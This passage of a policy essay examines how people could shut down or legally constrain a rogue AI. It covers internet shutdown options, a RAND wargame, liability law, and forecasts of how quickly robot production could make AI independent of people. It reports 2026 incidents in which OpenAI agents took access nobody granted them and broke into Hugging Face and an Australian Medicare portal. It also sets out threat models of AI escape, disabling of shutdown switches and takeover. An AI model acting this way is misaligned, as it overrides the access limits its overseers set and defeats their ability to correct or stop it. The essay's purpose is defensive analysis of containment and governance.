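His second option is to shut down the internet, either by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by disconnecting cables and exchange points. The internet has no central switch. Twelve organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States, operate the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Shutting down these servers would make most name lookups fail after about a day, but an AI could still connect using numerical addresses. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some routes would remain.

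Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without being able to coordinate online. Meanwhile, they would lose many of the payments, public safety systems and industrial controls that depend on the internet.

The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needed. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This software might have an advantage, since governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines. But a hunter free enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control. Nobody has built either tool for this purpose.

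Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, but that governments could have better options if they coordinated before a crisis. Because the remedies are so poor, Vermeer considers preventing such a crisis especially important.

Vermeer's pessimism applies once an AI has escaped to machines that nobody can list, so it doesn't show that people can't switch off AI in general. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, which he says are probably essential to a wider strategy. He thinks that if authorities could identify the targets, they would do better to cut power to a group of data centres, or to a whole region, than to use nuclear weapons. Cutting the power is still a strong option against a large model that can run only in a few hundred known buildings, provided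 that somebody does it early enough.

### Deciding without knowing who is attacking

A government with enough technical power to cut an AI off might still hesitate because it did not know what it was facing. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested this at RAND with an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". They ran it four times with a total of 50 participants, who played senior US national security officials advising the president. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

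In the first part, a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants did not know who was responsible. If they believed it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If they believed it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they believed it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to close networks and stop the AI from spreading. A government could not easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so misidentifying the attacker could make the correct response impossible.

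The second part took place a week later. The participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Many participants thought it might by then be nearly impossible to respond effectively. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and thought the government had a poor ability to shut down machines. Private companies owned much of the equipment, and some of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers that would also have to cooperate.

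The RAND team wrote the scenario, so its spread and timing are not predictions, and two hours of role-play can't show how long a real government would take to respond. But the attribution problem was realistic. Hugging Face suspected autonomous AI agents but did not know whose they were, and OpenAI at first approached the incident as a possible victim. The same confusion would be much more dangerous between governments that distrusted each other.

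Participants also identified actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. They save time because those in charge can start them before identifying the attacker.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes making some shutdowns automatic. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when measurements cross a safety limit. A similar circuit breaker could stop a group of AI agents if they began interacting dangerously. Because people would have made the decision in advance, this would remove much of the delay that mattered at OpenAI on 27 June.

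The paper recommends automatic breakers mainly for accidents, where separating the systems may end the problem. An AI that actively resists might adapt, so the paper proposes increasingly severe measures against it, each authorised by more senior people than the last.

| Class of response | What people would shut down | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre or similar facility | Recognising the problem early enough |
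| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, autonomous robots | Copies may be running on equipment that the authorities cannot reach |
| 2 | Essential infrastructure, including power supplies | The shutdown would itself cause a catastrophe |

This is a proposal, and nobody has tested it in a real emergency. It also doesn't cover how people would detect an incident and confirm that it was real, which is the first stage of the off switch. But the table shows that delay can greatly increase how much people have to shut down. At OpenAI in June, stopping one test would have been enough. If an AI had spread through many countries, stopping it might require turning off services that millions of people needed to survive.

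A breaker can also fail or become a target. Some participants in the RAND exercise suggested building shutdown switches physically into machines, because an AI that controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. Participants also raised concerns about security and civil rights. If the government had a switch to turn off every delivery robot in a city, the government or anyone who broke into the system could misuse it.

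### When people depend on the AI

OpenAI could turn off its research model with little disruption. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customers. The decision would have been harder if the model had been scheduling operations in hospitals or screening bank payments for fraud. People can come to depend on AI too, and this reverse dependence makes them slower to switch it off.

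Suppose that switching off an AI would prevent a disaster with a death toll of L, but that the shutdown would itself cause C deaths. If *p* is the probability that the disaster is really coming, and officials care only about the expected number of deaths, they should switch the AI off when:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If L is a million and the shutdown would kill 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance of disaster is enough to justify it. If hospitals and emergency services have become so reliant on the AI that a shutdown would kill 100,000 people, officials would need to think the chance was above 10%. They would need more evidence to reach that conclusion, and the AI would keep running while they collected it. The threshold would be even higher if the shutdown might fail.

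This sum makes the decision look more orderly than it would be. Officials would be inclined to wait, because they would not know any of the three numbers and would probably face more blame for deaths caused by their own order than for a disaster that might not have happened.

Different sectors would hesitate to switch off AI for different reasons. A hospital might still have doctors who could work without AI, but far fewer administrators who knew how to arrange thousands of appointments by hand. A bank that stopped using AI to check payments might have to delay them all or let more fraud through. Armed forces would worry about an enemy keeping its own systems running, so each country might refuse to switch off unless its rivals did too.

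An institution can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by keeping an alternative ready. This might be a second AI system from another developer, although that would not help if both systems had the same flaw or ran in the same data centre. The institution might also keep enough trained staff to run a reduced service by hand. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends protecting food, medicine and power supplies for the same reason. Officials are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know that people will still have these essentials. The paper suggests that a credible threat of shutdown might also discourage a takeover attempt, at least by an AI that valued its own survival.

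Jackson (2026) likewise argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy as agents become part of economic and social systems. Resilience can be hard to justify in an ordinary year, because a company that keeps 50 clerks in case its AI fails has higher costs than a competitor that dismisses them, and the safety benefit isn't visible until something goes wrong. Competition can therefore make a future shutdown more disruptive without anyone intending it.

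The slowest version of this process involves no attack to detect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* calls it "slow capture", in which people gradually hand over work, forget how to do it and lose any practical means of taking it back. Heavy use of AI does not by itself show that this has happened, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people who delegate decisions may still keep effective rights to overrule the AI and the means to replace it. An institution can check for slow capture by switching the AI off for a day, on a date it chooses, and seeing which services its staff can still provide.

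## Establish who is answerable and what that prevents

Someone deciding whether to switch off an AI needs the authority to do it and a reason not to delay. The law can supply both by making people answerable for what their machines do. An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign a contract, sue or be sued. Legislatures chose to give companies legal personality, but no major country has given it to AI, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws against doing so.

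An AI that depends on human-run infrastructure also depends on the people and companies legally answerable for it. A data centre has an owner, a cloud account has a customer and a chemical plant has a licence holder. Each can refuse an AI's requests, and each risks a lawsuit, a fine or prison if they agree and somebody gets hurt. An AI that wanted to build a factory would need steel, workers and people willing to take legal responsibility for it.

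A rogue AI may not struggle to find someone willing to sign for it. The AI manager of the San Francisco shop could hire staff because Andon Labs agreed to be their legal employer. A rogue AI might also use a stolen identity, or a company whose human director signs whatever he or she is sent. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may allow a company that has no human members and is run entirely by software. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and a bank would normally want to know who was behind such a company before opening an account.

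### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for relying on institutions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, without drastic new policies.

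Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world. An AI might understand electricity grids better than any engineer and still have no power over a grid until a utility connects it. They think forecasts of superintelligence often assume that power follows automatically from capability. In their view, people decide how much power to grant an AI and can grant less to systems they do not trust.

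They expect these decisions to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Companies first have to turn a new method into a product, and then organisations have to change how they work to use it. Most organisations would try an AI on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a system badly misunderstood its instructions, they would therefore find out long before letting it run a factory.

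Narayanan and Kapoor also think that firms have commercial reasons to avoid AI they cannot control. They point to driverless cars, where Waymo's caution helped it succeed. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise's owner later closed the robotaxi business. For systems that firms deploy, they recommend ordinary engineering controls, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs. They predict that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs. They describe all this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

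In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses the bar exam to illustrate the gap between capability and usefulness. An AI can pass it, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. He and Kapoor have also said where their view stops applying. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Both sides agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon, and that AI systems must not control critical systems.

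In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed expert persuaders, but the tests covered policy opinions and small donations, so they do not settle whether that prediction is right.

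The incidents of 2026 are a more serious problem for the essay. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took power that no one had decided to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI gave the agents too much access and monitored them too little, which is an ordinary failure of control with ordinary remedies. But if so, the power an AI can obtain depends on the most careless organisation it can reach, and other organisations' caution does not help much.

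### How the threat of paying prevents harm

A court cannot undo a disaster. Liability prevents harm only by changing what people do beforehand, when they work out what an accident would cost them. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the reasoning into a formula in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a $1 million alarm would cut the chance of a $500 million explosion by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so a factory owner who would have to pay for the explosion should buy the alarm. Insurers and lenders may require the alarm because they would share the loss.

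The formula fails when the loss is more than the owner could pay. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. A firm can lose only what it has, so in its own calculation L stops rising once the damage exceeds its assets.

Anthropic is a useful example because it is so rich. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* reports that only two non-bank companies had larger cash reserves at the end of June 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts its total assets on that date at $147.4 billion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic has since priced 956 million new shares at $83 each. The sale should add about $79 billion before fees, bringing total assets to roughly $227 billion.

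Suppose an AI disaster would cause $20 trillion of damage, about 17% of the $118 trillion the world produced in 2025. Suppose also that a $1 billion safeguard would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of that disaster.

- Expected damage avoided: 0.0001 × $20 trillion = $2 billion
- Expected payout avoided by the firm: 0.0001 × $227 billion = $22.7 million

The safeguard's value to the world is twice its price, but a firm that cared only about paying damages would not buy it. The firm's owners would also lose the value of their shares, about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so they have more at stake than the firm's assets. Their expected loss is still only $150 million.

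The victims would probably not get the whole $227 billion either, because suppliers might also have claims on a bankrupt firm. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases. Insurance might also fail to cover the shortfall. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

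Anthropic might still buy the safeguard. Its managers may want to prevent a disaster for its own sake, and the threat of prison can deter executives even if their company has little money. But liability alone gives a firm too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, and no one could bring a lawsuit after an extinction.

### Too many defendants, or none

Liability for a loss may deter nobody if each company expects another to pay, even when a single firm could afford it. One company may train a model, a second turn it into an agent, a third rent out the chips and a fourth give the agent a task. The agent may then get into a machine that a fifth company failed to secure. Each can blame the others, and a court may need years to divide the responsibility.

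A coalition of nonprofit groups suing AI developers relies on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The law helps victims of an AI that nobody directed, provided that they can trace it to a developer within the court's jurisdiction. They still have to prove that the developer's conduct caused the harm.

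Some operators are beyond the reach of any court. A criminal gang running a downloaded model has already accepted the risk of prison, and a foreign government can usually ignore a civil claim. A copy that runs on stolen computing power has no operator, and the person named on the account may be one of its victims. Liability can still encourage a developer to guard its weights before they escape, but it puts no pressure on the AI afterwards. The law can therefore prevent a listed company's product from injuring customers much more easily than it can prevent an escaped copy from acting for itself.

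### What happened after the incidents of 2026

Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal only because OpenAI admitted it. Documents released in parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the June intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, found the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A briefing for the responsible minister had called the incident "low impact" and stated it had no regulatory implications.

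Parliament's committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised in his place. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

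The embarrassment seems to have had some effect. OpenAI had taken 12 weeks to report the Medicare breach, but it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, as Kwon says in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It also began searching old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations worldwide. No court or regulator had ordered any of this, but OpenAI wants Australian customers and data centres, so it had good reason to repair its reputation. An operator with no business in the country might not have reported anything.

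The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It planned to demand documents and question senior executives about possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted the next day that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can obtain an order that carries penalties if broken.

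Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has suggested that companies should be liable for what their AI does because it is a tool. If someone tells a tool to do something and it obeys, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This argument works well against a company that blames its software, but less well when nobody gave the instruction, which is the first risk Anthropic describes in its share prospectus.

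Some plaintiffs want courts to act before a disaster. The nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November, asking for an order barring each company from developing any model more capable than its current best. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November. Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem because it does not depend on what a company could pay later. But a judge would have to impose it based on a risk that experts still dispute.

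### What the rules require

A legislature can also require safeguards and incident reports in advance. The table covers the rules most directly relevant to a loss of control, including a US bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | When developers must report | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | In force for general-purpose models | Without undue delay; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | May not cover a research model that the company has not released |
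| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Counts a loss of control as such only if someone is killed or injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Covers only the largest developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | In a House committee | Within 15 days | Leaves out structured tests and systems not offered to others |

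The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its revised product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A person injured by defective software can therefore claim compensation without proving the maker was careless. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

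Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill as written might not have covered it. A company that defied an emergency order would pay a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day, so it could pay that fine for some time.

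Other federal proposals would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers. For now, the main federal measure is the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about internal and external audits.

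Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump opposes most restrictions on the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may act sooner. But states face federal pressure too. A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

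Experts doubted that law would do much. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The specialists rated most of the measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and rated mandatory audits and mandatory standards among the least promising measures.

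The ratings date from January and February 2025, well before the incidents that made AI an election issue. They reflect what the specialists thought governments could realistically do, so a low rating is weak evidence that mandatory audits would fail if a government imposed them. The preference for disclosure looks sensible after the Medicare case, where nobody outside OpenAI could have acted until the company disclosed the problem.

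### When institutions need people less

All these checks assume that institutions will keep serving people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions do so partly because they need people's labour. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to obey it. Firms need employees, and customers with wages to spend. If AI does more of this work, people lose the leverage of being able to withhold it, even if no AI breaks a law or seizes anything.

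A long general strike would ruin a government that raises 90% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If taxes on automated companies later provided that 90% instead, the government could wait for the strikers to give up. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states that live on oil revenue, some of which have little need to listen to their citizens.

They expect economic, political and cultural changes to reinforce one another. Automated companies could use their wealth to influence governments, which could then write laws that favour more automation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a town that can no longer get a hospital built has lost some control, even if no AI blocked it.

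Liability offers little protection here because each step may be legal, profitable and approved by a named manager, and no single step injures anyone who could sue.

One objection is that people have leverage besides their labour. They vote, own shares and hold legal rights, and retired people often have considerable political influence without doing paid work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that votes and property rights have force only while officials, police and courts uphold them, and that AI could come to do those jobs too. Norway also supports the objection, since it became rich from oil and is still a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a country's initial institutions make a large difference. This gives established democracies some reassurance, but it does not show how they would fare if most people's labour lost its value.

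Another objection is that loyal AI could strengthen people's position. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, citizens could use them to read legislation, spot threats to their interests and organise a response. For this to work, ordinary people would need systems about as good as those that governments and large companies use, and they would have to notice the problem while they could still change the rules.

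Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a third reply, since people whose jobs consisted of controlling AI could still refuse. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether such jobs would last. People moved to mental work when machines took over physical work, and the post asks what would be left for them once machines did mental work too. Supervising AI may be some of what is left, for as long as people can understand what they are approving. A supervisor who approves everything because checking takes too long is still legally answerable but has very little control.

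## Project how fast the dependence could shrink

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. A scenario set in 2036 needs an estimate for that year, but people who have thought hard about how fast this dependence could shrink disagree by decades. They differ mainly over whether smarter software would soon lead to better machines, and how long it would take to build enough of them.

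### What would happen if the people left

In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector crosses as machines take over its work. She defines them by what would happen to output if the people or the machines suddenly disappeared. The table uses invented numbers for a sector whose normal output is 100.

| Threshold | The first time that | Output without people | Output without machines |
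|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines can produce anything at all by themselves | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | Losing the machines would cost more than losing the people | 50 | 30 |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left | 105 | 5 |

The share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra thinks farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yield without modern machinery, but all of it without people. She says no major sector has ever been able to do without people, though computers can at chess. A person who teams up with a chess program can avoid losing to another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

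Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to the whole AI production stack. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not be very surprised if it already had. Her best guess is that if AI agents were left alone today, they would get stuck and research would halt within weeks. We might not notice when research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. She expects parity perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, because millions of AI researchers would by then be speeding up the work.

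An AI that reached supremacy in research would still need people to run its power stations. Cotra argues that such an AI could learn physical jobs from far less data than current systems need. After that, automating production would mostly mean installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

An AI that could barely produce its own hardware would not be self-sufficient either, because it would also have to replace what breaks. If an AI population ran on 10 million chips and lost 9% of them a year, it would have to make 900,000 new ones every year just to stay the same size. A factory running at 1% of its normal output might not manage that.

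### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

The main gap is in physical machines rather than intelligence. Lee would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he thinks it would lack the physical bodies. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that by the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any job done remotely on a computer. She thought it might then take only a year or two to get enough machines under AI control to make more AI without people.

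She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and they could take over the work of suppliers who moved too slowly. This argument is convincing for software and chip design, but less so for mines and power grids, where a new owner would still need permits and would inherit decades-old equipment.

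Lee relies on his experience writing about delivery robots and driverless cars, which took much longer to spread than he expected. Cotra sees this as part of a wider split. People who expect slow change point out that growth in the richest economies has stayed near 2% a year through electricity, television and the internet. People who expect fast change point out that growth has sped up over the past 10,000 years. Each side can also explain why the other is wrong. Those who expect slow change have heard too many predictions of revolution, while those who expect fast change have heard too many vague warnings about bottlenecks. This may be why more debate has not brought them closer.

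### From a prototype to a fleet

Lee thinks that even if somebody built a humanoid robot tomorrow that could do everything a human body can, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that were cheap and easy to repair. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) provides figures for checking this. It estimates that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand, manufacturers could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. A rate of 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

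If output reached 5 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total number built would pass 100 million late in 2034, about seven years after the breakthrough, and a billion about three years later. Lee's range looks a little slow by comparison, though nobody can check the assumption that output would double every year after 2030.

If output doubles every year, half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old, so even robots that lasted only a year would delay the fleet's growth by only about a year. But robots that wore out so quickly would be expensive to own, so few businesses would buy them, and without buyers output would not keep doubling. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he is much less sure when someone will make a robot durable enough to start the process.

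Denain and Rivière find one component especially likely to hold up production. A precision reducer is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with force. Each humanoid in their estimate needs six of one type, the planetary gearbox, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about 30 times the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, and building that many would leave no gearboxes for any other industry. Gear makers could expand, since they don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of a chip factory. But robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes, so for a while manufacturers may have to choose between better hands and more robots.

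### How fast machines could build machines

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, study what they call an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build more AI and robots. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and eventually manufacturing becomes precise to the atom. The paper discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week, and how far natural resources would limit it. In the first phase, AI would probably need more human workers than it does now.

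The most detailed growth model is in Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers did all the work, with no other new technology, and calculated that output would double about once a year if the economy put all of it into expansion. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which gives the technical details, finds that output would still double in just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

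This is far faster than growth of 2% because Binder is describing a very different economy. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Investing much more in factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also make their workers, their owners could keep reinvesting.

The present economy makes too many haircuts and too few machine tools to start growing at that speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* begins with a simple model of the changeover. Investors put a share *s* of today's output into an automated sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If producing $1 of output a year takes *k* dollars of equipment and buildings, total output doubles after:

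t = ln(1 + g × k ÷ s) ÷ g

With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, doubling takes about 4.5 years if *s* is 13%, roughly the share of output that the United States now invests in physical capital. If *s* is only 0.1%, doubling takes about 12.5 years. Cutting investment 130-fold adds only eight years because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output. Delaying the doubling by law would therefore require keeping almost all investors out.

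Binder's fuller model tracks industries separately, and energy is the slowest of the important ones to expand. Energy output takes about 4.3 years to double if equipment runs the same hours as today, or 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock. After allowing for construction delays and for people consuming part of the gains, he estimates that the first doubling would take four to five years and later ones would be faster.

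These models start from the point when machines can already do every job. They estimate how fast a self-sufficient economy could grow, not when one will exist, which limits their use for judging an AI's dependence on people. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly complained that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

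Binder argues that if people still had to handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The remaining task may be a small problem for growth, but it would be a huge one for a rogue AI, because even an economy 20 times larger than today's would stop if the people doing that task stopped working.

### Chips, memory, power and construction

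Shortages could also slow the buildup long before it can proceed without human workers. Readers of Binder's first technical post argued about whether chips would be the main bottleneck. He replied that chips make up too small a share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that a larger category in his tables could hide a shortage. One reader suggested that production of ordinary chips might be easy to scale up, but not production of the EUV machines needed for the most advanced ones. This distinction seems right, because an industry's total spending does not show whether it relies on one supplier, and ASML cannot double its output just because customers offer twice the money.

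Another reader gave computer memory as an example of a rush for scarce parts. Three companies make most of the world's memory chips, and when demand from AI data centres surged in late 2025, prices rose much faster than production. New memory factories take years to build. Cotra, by contrast, sees the chip shortage as a reason to expect faster automation.

Power equipment and factories can take months or years to put in place. A new transformer may take more than two years to arrive. Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but Denain and Rivière say that similar projects outside China usually take at least two years. Converting an existing American car plant can take only 6 to 10 months. These delays matter a great deal in a scenario set in 2028, but much less in one set in 2045, because there would be time to build several generations of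 factories.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario in which the dependence disappears quickly. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and automates most of the economy by about 2029. In the version that ends in disaster, the US government, fearing it will lose a race with China, lets a misaligned AI build up a robot industry. The AI kills people only after it has enough robots to replace them.

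Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explained its pace to 80,000 Hours. The team looked at how fast countries had converted their industries for the Second World War, then guessed that a superintelligence could do it about five times faster. He reasoned that Elon Musk builds factories perhaps twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He expects it to buy or convert car factories and, until it has enough robots, to hire millions of unskilled people and guide them through their phones. He said regulation and ordinary friction would slow this down "enormously", which is why it takes a whole year in the scenario.

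The guess is bolder than it sounds. Denain and Rivière report that American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the war. Five years of such growth squeezed into one would multiply output by:

2.8⁵ ≈ 172

Starting from 16,000 humanoids a year, that would give about 2.75 million, more than five times as many as the world's current gearbox supply allows. A superintelligence might design a robot that needed fewer gears, but comparing it with a talented industrialist does not show that it could do so within months. In the same war, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

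It is too early to judge the robot forecasts in *AI 2027*, which are mostly for later years, but software progress has already proved hard to forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland said from the start that the scenario showed roughly the single most likely course, and that their median dates were later. Using a better forecasting model, they then delayed their median date for fully automated coding by three to five years. Progress in early 2026 was faster than they had expected, and the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not intervene, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

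Forecast dates were revised in both directions within about a year, once by at least three years, which suggests that nobody should rely heavily on any one date. The revisions also don't justify dismissing the scenario entirely, since the latest one was towards the scenario.

### Two curves that are not forecasts

Simple growth calculations show how sensitive the dates are. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots a year and doubled their output annually, after ten years they would be making:

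10,000 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240,000 robots a year

The projection depends heavily on the doubling time. The table uses the 2022 to 2025 trends that Denain and Rivière estimated for different kinds of robot.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years for output to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids | 5 |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots | 8 |
| 1 year | The example above | 10 |
| 33 months | Drones | 27 |
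| 98 months | Robotic arms | 81 |

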